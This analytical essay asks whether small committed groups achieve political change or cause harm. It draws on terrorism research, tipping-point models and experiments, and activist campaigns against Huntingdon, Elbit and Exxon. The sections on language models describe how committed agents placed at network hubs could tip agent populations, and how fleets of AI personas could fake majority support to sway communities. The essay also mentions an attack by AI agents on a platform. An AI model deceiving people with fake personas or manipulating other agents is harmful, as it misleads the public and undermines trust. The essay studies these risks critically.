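The best-known counterargument is about suicide attacks. Pape (2003), in *The Strategic Logic of Suicide Terrorism*, looked at the eleven suicide campaigns that had ended by 2001 and found that six coincided with policy changes in the attackers' favour. One fully achieved its territorial goal, three partly achieved theirs, one brought the Sri Lankan government into talks with the Tamil Tigers, and one ended with the release of Hamas's spiritual leader, Sheikh Ahmed Yassin. Pape considers a success rate of about half remarkable because military and economic pressure by states works less than a third of the time.

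The full success, in Beirut, is the strongest evidence anyone has that a small attack can move a great power. In October 1983 suicide bombers there killed 241 American service members and 58 French soldiers, and the peacekeepers left within months. Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoirs that the United States couldn't stay and "run the risk of another suicide attack on the Marines". But Lebanon wasn't very important to the United States, and Pape himself says that most of the gains he found were modest and that governments could reverse many of them. He expected more ambitious campaigns to fail.

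Abrahms objects that ten of the eleven campaigns targeted just three countries, six of them Israel. He also says that Pape never asks whether the groups achieved their core aims. Pape counts Israel's partial withdrawals from Gaza and the West Bank in the mid-1990s as two gains for Hamas, and Abrahms accuses him of ignoring a 167 percent rise in the number of Israeli settlers. This is a little unfair, since Pape's article mentions that Israeli settlement almost doubled. But Abrahms is right that the growth in settlement makes the withdrawals look like a small gain for a group that wanted Israel gone.

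Pape's and Abrahms's findings are closer than they appear. Pape describes only three of the six policy changes as clearly due to the attackers' pressure, and all three involve Hezbollah or the Tamil Tigers, the same two groups that account for every success in Abrahms's count. Three of eleven campaigns is 27 percent, no better than Pape's figure for pressure by states. Most of the remaining disagreement is about whether Israel withdrew because of Hamas's bombings or because it had already agreed to withdraw in the Oslo Accords.

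*Rewarding Bad Behavior* (2014), a study of Africa by Jakana Thomas, poses a more serious challenge. Thomas followed 106 rebel groups month by month from 1989 to 2010, recording how many successful terrorist attacks each group carried out, whether the government held formal talks with it the following month, and what the government conceded. The predicted chance of talks was about 30 percent with no attacks, roughly double that after ten, and about 88 percent after twenty. Groups that carried out ten attacks in a month also won substantial concessions at almost twice the rate of groups that carried out none, and the link between attacks and concessions held when she counted only political concessions.

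However, few groups carried out close to ten attacks in a month. The average was 0.36, and on Thomas's figures a single attack raises the chance of talks only from 30 to about 33 percent. Rebels may also step up their attacks when they expect talks, to strengthen their bargaining position. Measuring attacks a month earlier reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

Thomas and Fortna are mostly studying different kinds of violence, so their results conflict less than they appear to. Thomas finds that 45 of her 106 African groups used terrorism, while Fortna, over a largely overlapping period, finds none in sub-Saharan Africa that did. Fortna counts only indiscriminate bombings of civilians, whereas Thomas's data include assassinations and armed assaults, often on government officials and property. Thomas argues that terrorism works when attackers choose their victims, because it shows people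 that the government can't protect those who cooperate with it, and she grants that indiscriminate attacks can backfire. The two also measure success differently, and a group that gets a meeting by bombing can still lose the war years later.

It seems that violence can help rebels win talks and some concessions, particularly if they are already fighting a civil war and choose their targets. Random attacks on civilians usually seem to make a final victory or settlement less likely. It is harder to say whether a very small group could also win talks and concessions through violence.

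A group can also lose and still advance its cause. Coe, Schram and Yoo (2024), in *Terrorism Works, for Its Supporters*, accept that terrorists rarely achieve their own policy goals. They argue on theoretical grounds that a government may give the group's supporters some of what they want so that they stop funding and helping the group, which makes it easier to defeat. Northern Ireland could be an example, since the IRA didn't get a united Ireland but the 1998 settlement guaranteed Irish nationalists a share in government. Abrahms would count that outcome as a failure if the aim was unification, though many nationalists presumably thought the share in government was worth having.

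### Whether most terrorists are trying to win

The essayist Gwern Branwen thinks terrorist groups fail too consistently for bad luck to explain it. In *Terrorism Is Not About Terror*, he argues that most people join for friendship and status, and that the political programme is secondary. He starts from a list of puzzles Abrahms published in 2008. The groups turn down generous compromises, change their demands, leave many attacks unclaimed, fight rivals who want the same things, and carry on when their cause is hopeless or already won. This behaviour makes more sense if members mainly want to keep their friends and standing than if they mainly want to change policy.

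Branwen draws on several studies of members of armed groups. Colombian guerrillas who stayed until their groups demobilised did so partly for company and because belonging made them feel important. Within cells of three to six people, recruiters of Palestinian suicide bombers built up a mutual commitment to die. Financial records from al-Qaeda in Iraq suggest that its members gave up at least half of their expected lifetime income, so they can't have joined for the money.

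A companion essay, *Terrorism Is Not Effective*, argues that these groups often fail because they are incompetent. In one large database, only 35 percent of attacks injured anyone. Many attackers prepare badly, and some people acting alone, largely on impulse, have killed more people than most organised groups do after months of planning. Organisations also spend much of their money on themselves. Al-Qaeda in Iraq's provincial leadership sent its local branches about $2,700 for each additional attack, although the materials usually cost very little. Most of its spending went on people, including the families of dead and imprisoned members.

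The evidence for incompetence is fairly convincing, but the case for inferring motive from it is weaker. Someone might give up half their income because they are lonely and want friends, or because they believe in the cause. Incompetence may also result from the difficulty of practising in secret, or from capable people usually having better options. Some of Abrahms's puzzles also fit poorly with other evidence. He claims that terrorist groups seldom become peaceful political parties, yet of the groups in RAND's data that ended, 43 percent did so through a political settlement.

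Branwen accepts that, if he is right about motives, the record is also a poor guide to what a really devoted group could do. In an appendix on "true fanatics", he argues that most people value comfort and life too much to pursue any cause by the most effective means, and that the few who don't can be very dangerous. His example is the September 11 attacks, which cost a million or two dollars at most and led the United States to spend trillions. On this account, the success rate is low partly because committed groups are rare and many of the groups counted would not qualify.

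### Losing while doing great harm

Many of the groups in these studies are not small. Fortna includes only wars that reached 1,000 battle deaths, which rules out the smallest and weakest groups. FARC had well over 10,000 fighters at its peak. If groups of that size usually fail to get what they want, smaller ones probably do worse, and RAND's figures suggest that they do. But this argument is about winning. Fortna's data, the best comparison available, can't show how much damage a group of twenty typically does. The data also leave out al-Qaeda's attacks on the United States, including the one by nineteen hijackers, because those attacks crossed borders and weren't part of a civil war.

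Some of the evidence concerns harm directly, and it mostly supports the sceptics. Fortna cites research showing that in some databases most terrorist groups have never killed anyone. Together with the finding that most attacks injure nobody, this makes it very likely that the typical small group not only fails politically but also does little physical damage.

But a group can lose and still do enormous harm. Abrahms scores Shining Path, a Maoist movement in Peru, as having had no success, and police captured its leader in 1992. It probably never had more than a few thousand armed members. Peru's truth commission later estimated that the war killed about 69,000 people, and it held Shining Path responsible for roughly half of the deaths reported to the commission. Abrahms's scale, which runs from "no success" to "total success", gives Shining Path the same score as Revolutionary Nuclei, a Greek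 group little known abroad.

Fortna's finding about the length of wars also suggests that terrorism could fail on her scale and still increase the total harm. If it helps rebel groups survive while making a settlement less likely, it prolongs wars that they can't win, and each extra year means more deaths and more spending for the state.

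## The case that small groups matter when they win over larger ones

Most of the groups that won in RAND's data were no longer small when they won. Some researchers think this is how small groups usually come to matter. On this view, a few committed people do little damage themselves but can change what others do, and an institution suffers once enough of its workers, soldiers or customers have changed sides. That would explain why most small groups achieve little while a few seem to change a whole country. The view's importance depends on how many committed people it takes to shift everyone else. Researchers have estimated this number, though mostly for very simple tasks.

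### The naming game

The standard model is the naming game, in which pairs of players try to agree on a word for something. Each player keeps a list of words, and the group repeats these steps:

1. Chance picks one player as the speaker and another as the listener.
2. The speaker says a random word from their own list.
3. If the listener doesn't have that word, they add it to their list.
4. If the listener already has it, both players cross out all their other words.

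Groups that play for long enough settle on a single word, even though nobody is in charge and no rule requires them to agree.

*Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2011) added a committed minority who always say the word A and ignore whatever they hear. Everyone else starts with the word B. An ordinary player who hears A for the first time adds it and holds both words. If they next talk to a committed player, they may well drop B, but if they next talk to someone who holds only B, they will probably drop A. A small minority therefore keeps creating undecided players, whom the majority keeps winning back.

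If $p$ is the share of committed players, and $n_A$, $n_B$ and $n_{AB}$ are the shares of ordinary players who hold only A, only B or both, then the share holding only B changes at the rate

$$\frac{dn_B}{dt} = -n_A n_B - p\,n_B + n_{AB}^2 + n_{AB}n_B$$

The first two terms are B's losses, when its holders hear A from a convert or a committed player. The last two are its gains, when undecided players return to B after meeting one another or someone who still holds it. Undecided players also say A half the time, so as their number grows, everyone hears A more often. Solving the equations for a very large population shows how suddenly this takes over:

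| Committed to A | Hold only B | Hold both | Won over to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 88.6% | 5.5% | 0.9% |
| 9% | 74.1% | 12.0% | 4.9% |
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 90% |

The switch happens when the committed minority reaches 9.79 percent of the group, a share researchers call the critical mass and Xie and colleagues round to 10 percent. A smaller minority still wins eventually in any finite group, but the time it takes grows exponentially with the group's size, so in a large group it effectively never wins. Above the critical mass, the time grows only with the logarithm of the group's size, so a million people take about twice as long as a thousand.

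In the model, anyone can meet anyone, there are only two options, and nobody is committed to the old one. Players also lose almost nothing by switching, and Xie and colleagues say the model suits situations where that is true. Giving each player only a few contacts lowers the threshold slightly.

Other changes to the rules matter more. In *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (2015), the critical mass falls to about 7 percent if only the listener updates their list. *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017), a primer by the physicist Andrea Baronchelli, gives a range of 10 to 40 percent if people differ in how committed they are. The most extreme result comes from *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (2021), whose model lets people talk in groups and sometimes fail to agree. In one simulation, based on real contacts among 327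 people, a single committed person changed everyone's mind. That run was illustrative and used a carefully chosen setting, so it shows that this outcome is possible under the model's rules but is little evidence of how often one person could do it.

Xie and colleagues suggest that the American civil rights movement fits their 10 percent figure, since it rose shortly after Black Americans passed that share of the population. This is unconvincing, because Black Americans were well over 10 percent throughout the nineteenth century, and belonging to a group by birth isn't the same as campaigning for a cause.

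### An experiment with 194 people

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested the idea on 194 people, whom they recruited online and divided into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round the players met in random pairs, looked at a picture of a face and typed a name for it. They gained 10 cents if the two names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't, though nobody's total could fall below zero. Players saw only their partner's answer and didn't know how big the group was.

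Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then had a planted minority, whom the other players couldn't identify, start typing a different name and stick to it. In five groups the minority made up 21 percent or less, and it failed each time. By the last round, an average of 6 percent of the ordinary players in those groups were using the new name. In the other five groups the minority made up between 25 and 31 percent, and it won over most of the ordinary players each time. In one pair of groups, one extra person in the minority made the difference between failure and success.

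Players seem to have switched to the new name because they remembered only recent rounds, even though three quarters of the group still used the old name and matching them paid better. Centola and colleagues could predict about 80 percent of choices by assuming that players typed whichever name they had seen most often in roughly their last twelve rounds. The chance that the new name fills at least seven of a player's last twelve rounds is about 1.4 percent if a quarter of partners use it, but only about 0.07 percent if 15 percent do. Each player who switches makes the new name a little more common, so a difference of ten percentage points in the minority's size can decide the outcome.

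With that memory length, the model's critical mass is 24.2 percent for large populations. Centola and colleagues (2018) show in their supplementary materials that it rises to 40 percent if people remember a hundred rounds, and falls below 10 percent if they like the new option twice as much as the old one. The researchers say that 25 percent isn't a universal figure.

Ten groups is a small sample, but the successes and failures are clearly separated. A bigger problem is that the planted players lost nothing by holding out. In a group of 24 with six holdouts, an ordinary player who keeps the old name gains about 5 cents a round, while a holdout playing for real money would lose about 6 cents. The experiment therefore shows what happens once a quarter of a group has accepted such losses indefinitely, but not whether a quarter of any real group would accept them.

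### Agreeing on a name and changing a conviction

Players in these games want to match one another and don't care which name wins, so they will drop the old one as soon as they expect others to. A conviction is different because people care about its content. Someone who thinks a war is just won't change their mind merely because a quarter of their colleagues disagree. Centola and colleagues acknowledge that emotional attachment to established behaviour can add resistance. In their model, a mild preference for the old option raises the critical mass only a little, but the model doesn't include anyone who would always refuse to switch.

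In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, a laboratory study by James Andreoni and colleagues, the players' own preferences changed gradually, so they had to weigh what they now wanted against the pressure to conform. The naming game leaves out this conflict, so the study is closer to real life, though still a long way from religion or politics. People may also agree that something should change and still do nothing. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* notes that moving first often puts people at a disadvantage, even when everyone shares reasons to move.

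Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026), in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, distinguish conventions, which spread because people copy their neighbours, from rules that rest on sanctions, values or authority, and they model only conventions. In many versions of their model, a committed minority that moves around always wins if it has enough time. That result is more plausible for slang than for a tax code, because institutions have formal rules and people with the power to enforce them. An army, for example, can court-martial soldiers who stop saluting. Institutions also have committed people of their own, such as career officers and company founders, whom the simple models leave out.

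Still, some parts of an institution work like a naming game. A soldier under a shaky government may disobey orders only if the rest of the unit will too. Depositors may leave their money in a bank as long as they expect others to do the same. In March 2023, after several prominent investors advised companies to move their money out of Silicon Valley Bank, customers tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day, and regulators closed the bank the next morning. The bank had already suffered heavy losses, and the investors weren't really a committed group. But the case shows that a few people can do great harm when many others base their decisions on what those around them do.

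This view also gives only limited support to the claim that small groups matter, because a critical mass can be a large number of people. Ten percent of Britain's population is about seven million, and a quarter of a company with 40,000 employees is 10,000. A handful of people could reach these shares only in a small body such as a twelve-member board, where three would be enough, and they would then have to rely on that body's authority to affect everyone else.

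### The 3.5 percent rule

Activists often cite a much lower figure. The political scientist Erica Chenoweth studied mass campaigns against governments and found that they almost always succeeded when 3.5 percent of the population took part in a peak event. An organiser quoted in Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) called the figure "kind of a golden rule" among activists.

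Though a small share, 3.5 percent of the population is still a large group, about 12 million people in the United States and 2.4 million in Britain.

The figure also measures something different from a critical mass. The committed players in the naming game are there before anyone changes their mind, whereas a crowd of 12 million consists mostly of people others have already persuaded. A movement that can gather such a crowd probably has many more sympathisers at home, and the government may already be losing control, so it's hard to tell how much the crowd itself achieved. A few hundred organisers may have started it, but the rule gives no estimate of how often so few people manage that.

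*Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (Chenoweth, 2024) calls the rule a tendency, not a law. Bahrain's protest movement of 2011 to 2014 appears to have failed decisively even though more than 6 percent of the population took part at its peak, which would be over 70,000 people. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates sent forces to support the government. Most successful movements never reached 3.5 percent, so the threshold isn't necessary either. Chenoweth thinks organisation, momentum and strategic leadership probably matter as much as numbers, and often come first. The Commons Library, an online collection for campaigners, adds Chenoweth's warning that the data cover attempts to overthrow governments or win self-determination, so the rule may not apply to other goals, such as activists' campaigns against companies.

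Chenoweth's wider claim that peaceful campaigns work much better than violent ones is also disputed. Crabtree and Holbein (2026) reanalysed the international data in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?* and found no clear basis for a large advantage, though they add that this isn't evidence that nonviolence backfires. Their result doesn't refute the 3.5 percent rule, which concerns the size of a campaign, but it suggests caution about precise figures drawn from a fairly small number of very different countries.

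### Committed minorities among language models

Researchers have run the same tests on language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had copies of a single model play a game in random pairs. Each copy chose one of two letters, gaining 100 points for a match and losing 50 for a mismatch. It could see only its last few rounds, and the prompt didn't mention a wider group. The copies still settled on a shared letter, usually the same one in each run, even though single copies with no history showed no clear preference.

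The researchers then started groups in full agreement on one letter and added copies that always chose the other. They counted how many it took to overturn the favoured letter, meaning the one that groups tended to settle on, and how many it took to overturn the other letter:

| Model | To overturn the favoured letter | To overturn the other letter |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 6 of 48 (12.5%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
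| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10 of 24 (42%) | None |
| Llama 2 70B | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

The critical mass therefore ranges from 2 to 67 percent of the group, so it can be a majority. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the less favoured letter on their own. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and their successors may behave differently, but the threshold will probably still depend heavily on the model and on which option the group starts with. Group size can matter too. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) found that it changes collective preferences in ways that are nonlinear and differ between models.

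Two papers from October 2026 seem to disagree about whether it also matters who talks to whom. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) simulated 10,000 agents using response patterns taken from four models. In a network where a few agents had many contacts and most had few, the median critical mass was about 3 percent if the committed agents held the best-connected positions, 16 percent if they were placed at random, and 35 percent if they held the least connected positions. This resembles the earlier finding that removing hubs breaks up a network much faster than random failures do, except that here the hubs keep working and spread the minority's view. The paper mentions the July 2026 attack by OpenAI agents on the AI platform Hugging Face as an example of what large groups of agents can do.

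The results varied widely around the medians. In some tests, 1 to 32 committed agents out of 10,000 were enough, while 27 others required at least 95 percent of the population.

Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured how eight small models changed their confidence in a claim after hearing another agent's view. He used the results to simulate 10,000 agents on 27 networks, and found that network connectivity explained essentially none of the variation in the group's final confidence. The model and the wording of the messages mattered far more. Groups built from four of the eight models became confident in false claims, such as that goldfish have a three-second memory.

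The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Passaro and colleagues also found that the choice of network rarely affects which word wins when no agents are committed. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word came out ahead on every network. Their large effect comes from where the committed agents are placed, whereas Dhayalkar's result is about how densely the whole network is connected. Someone attacking a group of agents could therefore gain a lot from placing committed agents in the right positions, even if rewiring the network would do little.

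They differ more on what committed agents achieve. Dhayalkar fixed up to 10 percent of the agents at 95 percent confidence that a claim was true. These stubborn agents moved the group's average confidence by at most 15 percentage points, but they made agreement much rarer. With Llama 3.1 8B, the share of runs that ended in agreement fell from 100 percent to zero. Dhayalkar concludes that stubborn agents divide a group without winning it over.

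Part of this may come from how he measures agreement. A run counts as agreement if the standard deviation of the agents' confidence is below 0.12. Suppose that 10 percent of agents are fixed at 0.95 and all the others agree exactly on 0.30. If the measure includes the stubborn agents, as it appears to, the standard deviation is

$$(0.95 - 0.30)\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9} = 0.195$$

and the run counts as a failure to agree, even though the stubborn agents have persuaded no one and divided no one else. The finding that they don't win the others over looks sturdier. But Dhayalkar tested only minorities of up to 10 percent over 30 rounds, and many of the thresholds that Passaro and colleagues found are higher than that. The tasks also differ, since the naming game rewards agents for matching and Dhayalkar's agents were judging whether something was true. If that difference explains the results, language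 models resemble people in being easier to move on a convention than on a belief.

### Fake majorities

In all these tests, the result depends on the share of voices that people hear, and one person can control many voices online. In a forum with 900 real members, 300 fake accounts would make up 25 percent of all accounts. Running them with human staff is expensive, because someone has to write the posts and keep 300 personalities consistent.

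*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and 20 colleagues, *Science*, 2026) argues that AI removes most of that cost. It describes fleets of AI personas that keep a stable identity and memory, pursue a common goal in different words, and adapt to the replies they get. Older bot networks were easier to spot because they repeated the same text at the same times. A single operator could run thousands of these personas. By posting in many communities at once and liking one another's posts, they could create a false appearance of majority support for an opinion. People often judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it, so some would come to share it and pass it on.

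The best-known real attempt suggests that winning over a larger group is harder than it sounds. During the 2016 American election, Russia's Internet Research Agency ran fake accounts on Twitter. One percent of users accounted for 70 percent of the exposure to its posts, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues cite this result themselves, and in the preprint of their article (2025) they also noted that field experiments on online manipulation find modest attitude changes, if any. They attribute the Russian result partly to the limits of human labour, and add that the operation also aimed to spread distrust, so its failure to change votes doesn't prove that it failed overall.

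This answer is reasonable, since the Russian posts were a small part of what most users saw. A threshold model would predict no effect at that scale, and a much larger fleet might do better. But the answer is hard to test, because one can say of any failed influence campaign that it was too small. Language models have shifted firmly held beliefs in laboratory conversations, which is some evidence that AI can persuade people. However, a conversation that someone has agreed to join is very different from a stranger's post in a busy feed, and no one has yet shown that a fleet of AI personas changed a real community's views. Schroeder and colleagues expect the harms to depend on how platforms respond and whether people move to sources they trust.

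The evidence is especially thin for the article's suggestion that AI personas could tip norms into action. The article cites the experiment with 194 people naming a face, and suggests that the personas might work from the edges of a social network, where protests often begin. But in the simulations by Passaro and colleagues, committed agents placed at the edges had to make up a median of 35 percent of the population, more than with any other placement. A fleet of personas would apparently do much better with a few well-connected accounts, but new fake accounts start with no followers.

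## How activist networks put pressure on companies and governments

A campaign against a company may need to win over only the company's bank, which is far fewer people than ten percent of a population. Activists have used this approach, with very different methods, against the animal-testing firm Huntingdon Life Sciences, the arms manufacturer Elbit Systems and the oil company ExxonMobil. Each time, a fairly small group put much of its effort into third parties that the target needed and that had little reason to resist.

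### Huntingdon Life Sciences

Huntingdon tested drugs and chemicals on animals for other companies. In 1997 a television documentary showed staff at its British laboratory hitting beagles, and two years later a few activists founded Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty (SHAC) to close the firm down.

Pressure on Huntingdon itself was unlikely to work, because giving in meant going out of business. A firm that would lose £20 million by closing has reason to put up with harassment that costs it almost that much. But if its bank expects to earn only £200,000 from the firm, the bank has reason to leave once harassment costs it more than that. In this example, driving away the bank takes about a hundredth as much harassment, measured in losses to the target, as closing the firm directly.

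SHAC publicised the names of companies that dealt with Huntingdon, and its supporters targeted their offices, staff and sometimes staff's homes. The Royal Bank of Scotland withdrew a loan of about £22 million in early 2001. Stephens, an American investment bank, stepped in and then left about a year later. The insurance broker Marsh dropped Huntingdon in 2002 and the auditor Deloitte did so in 2003. In September 2005 the New York Stock Exchange postponed the parent company's listing on the morning its shares were due to start trading. These firms only had to decide that Huntingdon's business wasn't worth the trouble, not that animal testing was wrong.

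SHAC described itself as a lawful campaign against cruelty, and many of its supporters only wrote letters and demonstrated. Others damaged cars and homes, posted hoax bombs and falsely accused managers of being paedophiles. In February 2001 masked attackers beat Huntingdon's managing director, Brian Cass, with clubs outside his house. Defenders of animal research said the tests were necessary for safe medicines, and prosecutors called the campaign blackmail.

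Huntingdon survived partly because the British government replaced the firms that left. The Bank of England gave it an account, and the government insured it when commercial insurers wouldn't. Neither had customers whom protesters could scare away. Then, in 2005, Parliament made it a specific offence to threaten or commit crimes to make someone stop dealing with an animal research organisation. The United States passed a similar law the next year.

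Prosecutions ended the campaign. In 2006 an American jury convicted six activists, mostly for running a website and coordinating harassment that other people carried out, and the longest sentence was six years. In May 2007 about 700 police officers raided addresses in Britain and elsewhere in Europe. A British judge jailed seven people in January 2009 for between four and eleven years, and more were jailed in 2010. SHAC carried on in a weaker form and closed in 2014, while Huntingdon was still in business. As with the Scattered Spider hackers, a few organisers accounted for much of the harm, so the campaign couldn't easily recover once they were in prison.

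### Palestine Action

Palestine Action set out in 2020 to drive Elbit, whose parent company is Israel's largest arms manufacturer, out of Britain. The High Court's *R(Ammori) v SSHD* (2026) cites a police count of 385 "direct actions", some against banks, insurers and landlords that dealt with Elbit. The group published an *Underground Manual* that told readers to form small cells of people they trusted and directed them to a list of targets. Its mailing list had 20,000 names, but its co-founder Huda Ammori didn't tell the court how many people had signed up to take action.

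Some of the third parties gave in. Elbit's only recruitment agency in Britain stopped working with the company in 2023 after weeks of protests, according to Middle East Monitor's *Recruitment company cuts ties with Israel's largest weapons company, Elbit Systems* (2023), which relied on Palestine Action's own announcement.

Three attacks did most of the known damage. In 2022, activists caused more than £1 million of damage at a Glasgow factory owned by Thales, another arms company. In June 2024, a group broke into Instro Precision, an Elbit subsidiary in Kent, and prosecutors put the damage at more than £1 million. The Jerusalem Post's *Palestine Action activists guilty over attack on UK defense company* reports that in December 2026 a jury convicted eight people over that raid. That is at least £125,000 of damage per person convicted. The third attack, on Elbit's site near Bristol in August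 2024, cost £1.2 million, which Elbit's insurer paid.

The campaign may also have cost Elbit a good deal in security and lost business. Its British arm made an operating loss of £4.7 million in 2024 after a profit of £3.8 million in 2023, according to *Israeli firm Elbit shutters Bristol site in UK amid repeated harassment*, JNS's summary of *Guardian* reporting. Elbit sold one British subsidiary in 2022 after 18 months of protests, and another in 2024 after security costs had cut its profit by 75 percent. It also shut a site in Bristol. In December 2026 the new owner of Elbit's former drone factory in Staffordshire said it would stop dealing with Elbit. The Ditch's *Palestine Action campaign forces Elbit Systems to sell British factory* (2026) credits the activists with the factory's sale, which is plausible given the earlier sales, though companies also sell factories for commercial reasons.

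Activists claim to have shut four of Elbit's ten British sites, according to Green Left's *Britain*, though the High Court counted sixteen sites. The parent company was little affected. Its revenue rose by about 14 percent in 2024 to $6.8 billion. The British arm went from profit to loss, but the swing of about £8.5 million was less than 0.2 percent of the parent's revenue. The campaign probably did outsized harm to the subsidiary, but there is little sign that it reduced the supply of weapons to Israel.

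### The ban and the court rulings

The British government had been considering a ban on Palestine Action since late 2024. On 20 June 2025 three activists broke into the air force base at Brize Norton and sprayed red paint into the engines of two aircraft. The Home Secretary, Yvette Cooper, confirmed the same day that she would ban the group as a terrorist organisation. Her officials had told her they knew of no earlier ban based on serious damage to property. Since 5 July 2025, joining the group or inviting support for it has carried a prison sentence of up to 14 years.

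Ammori challenged the ban, and the courts disagreed about it:

| Date | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 4 July 2025 | High Court and Court of Appeal | Refused to delay the ban |
| 30 July 2025 | High Court | Allowed a full challenge to go ahead |
| 17 October 2025 | Court of Appeal | Upheld that decision; the challenge went ahead on four grounds |
| 13 February 2026 | High Court | Ruled the ban unlawful but left it in force during an appeal |
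| 15 June 2026 | Court of Appeal | Ruled the ban lawful |
| July 2026 | Supreme Court | Agreed to hear Ammori's appeal |
| 4–5 November 2026 | Supreme Court | Heard the appeal and reserved judgment |

The High Court found the ban disproportionate, largely because officials had classed only three of the 385 actions as terrorism and police could prosecute those under ordinary criminal law. In *Ammori v SSHD* (2026), the Court of Appeal held that the Home Secretary could consider everything the group did, the risk of worse attacks and the extra powers a ban would give the police. It noted that the group had carried out 158 actions in about the ten months before June 2025, 28 of which did significant damage.

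Both courts, however, rejected Ammori's claim that the group was non-violent and in the tradition of peaceful civil disobedience, because it worked in secret and tried to intimidate companies into ending their business with Elbit. The Court of Appeal also accepted that the ban would deter some people from lawful protest. Supporting the Palestinian cause and demonstrating against Elbit both remain legal.

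Jurors have been divided too. In February 2026 a jury acquitted six people of aggravated burglary over the Bristol raid but couldn't agree on other charges, Middle East Eye reported. A later jury convicted four of them of criminal damage. It also convicted one of the four of inflicting grievous bodily harm on a police officer, whose spine he had fractured with a sledgehammer. According to The Jewish Chronicle's *Palestine Action activists jailed over Elbit factory raid* (2026), the judge found that the raid was an act of terrorism and imposed sentences ranging from four years and eight months to seven years and eight months. In August another jury convicted one of eight further defendants of criminal damage but couldn't reach verdicts on the other seven, according to Novara Media's *Jury Refuses to Convict Palestine Action Activists* (2026).

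*Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Johnson* (Johnson, 2026) notes that none of the four jailed in June had a previous conviction. They fit the definition of committed people better than the Scattered Spider hackers do, though the group's manual also advised readers on how to avoid arrest.

Ammori says that Palestine Action doesn't advocate violence and exists to save lives by disrupting the supply of weapons (The Jewish Chronicle, *Palestine Action proscription is lawful, Court of Appeal rules*, 2026). Two British Jewish organisations told the Supreme Court that its activists had attacked Jewish charities and businesses, while a group of pro-Palestinian Jewish organisations called this a misrepresentation (The Jewish Chronicle, *Supreme Court defers verdict on Palestine Action ban appeal*, 2026). By then police had made more than 4,000 arrests linked to support for the group since the ban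 (Tobin, *UK ban on Palestine Action is challenged at top court*, 2026), many times the number of people known to have taken part in the raids. Responding to a campaign can therefore burden a government more than the campaign itself does.

### Engine No. 1 and ExxonMobil

In December 2020, Engine No. 1, a new investment fund with about twenty employees, began a campaign to replace four of Exxon's directors. It owned roughly 0.02 percent of the company, a stake worth some $40 million. It argued that Exxon had wasted shareholders' money on expensive projects and had no serious plan for a world that used less oil. Exxon had just lost $22 billion in a year, so the argument appealed even to investors who didn't care about the climate.

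Shareholders elect a company's directors, usually with one vote per share. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, which manage other people's savings, together held about 20 percent of Exxon, a thousand times Engine No. 1's stake. All three backed some of Engine No. 1's candidates, as did several large pension funds. In May 2021 Engine No. 1 won three of the twelve board seats. Reuters reported that the campaign cost it $12.5 million, while Exxon had expected to spend at least $35 million on top of its usual costs.

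It's debatable whether Engine No. 1's campaign harmed Exxon. Exxon's managers lost a vote and some control, but Engine No. 1 said it was trying to make the company more valuable. Engine No. 1's employees weren't risking prison, so they don't count as a committed group. The case is useful because it shows the same method used without any crime or much sacrifice.

Engine No. 1's campaign at Exxon also shows how little a victory may change. In January 2022 Exxon promised to cut net emissions from its own operations to zero by 2050, but not emissions from the fuel it sells, which causes most of the pollution. In October 2023 it agreed to buy Pioneer, a large American oil producer, for about $60 billion. Climate campaigners could reasonably call that a defeat. Engine No. 1's supporters could answer that the new directors were there to improve Exxon's spending decisions. Their effect on its profits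 is hard to judge because oil prices rose after Russia invaded Ukraine.

### What the campaigns had in common

| | Huntingdon | Palestine Action | Engine No. 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | A few organisers, with supporters in several countries | Unknown number of activists; 20,000 on a mailing list | About 20 employees |
| Third parties | Banks, insurers, auditors, a stock exchange | Banks, insurers, landlords, a recruitment agency | Investment and pension funds |
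| Methods | Lawful protest, threats, vandalism, some violence | Blockades, break-ins, property damage, some violence | Nominating directors and lobbying shareholders |
| Cost imposed | Loss of bank, insurer and auditor | Over £3 million in three raids, plus security | At least $35 million expected |
| Result | The firm survived | Elbit closed or sold several sites | Three of twelve board seats |
| Institution's reply | State banking and insurance, new laws, prison | Terrorism ban, prison | Fought the vote, then accepted the result |

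The third parties gave way for different reasons. Huntingdon's bank wanted to avoid trouble, whereas Exxon's large shareholders were already unhappy with the company and risked almost nothing by voting against its managers. The difference affects how long a success lasts. A company can replace a frightened supplier with one that is harder to frighten, and in Huntingdon's case the state took on that role. Exxon could not replace its shareholders before the vote, and the result was binding.

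Whether pressure is legal depends on how a group applies it. Anyone may ask a bank to drop a client, picket its head office peacefully or close an account in protest, and a shareholder may campaign against directors. Threatening the bank's staff or smashing its windows is a crime, however good the cause. In practice, a bank may not be able to separate the lawful pressure from the criminal. If it receives polite letters in the same month that its windows are broken, it will probably take the letters more seriously than it otherwise would, even if their writers had nothing to do with the damage.

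### Campaigns that went nowhere

An activist with a small stake will lose if the large funds vote the other way. In 2022 the billionaire investor Carl Icahn tried to put two directors on the board of McDonald's because he objected to how its suppliers kept pregnant pigs. He owned just 200 shares. He was far richer and better known than Engine No. 1, yet his candidates won only about 1 percent of the vote. The large funds apparently saw no financial reason to support him.

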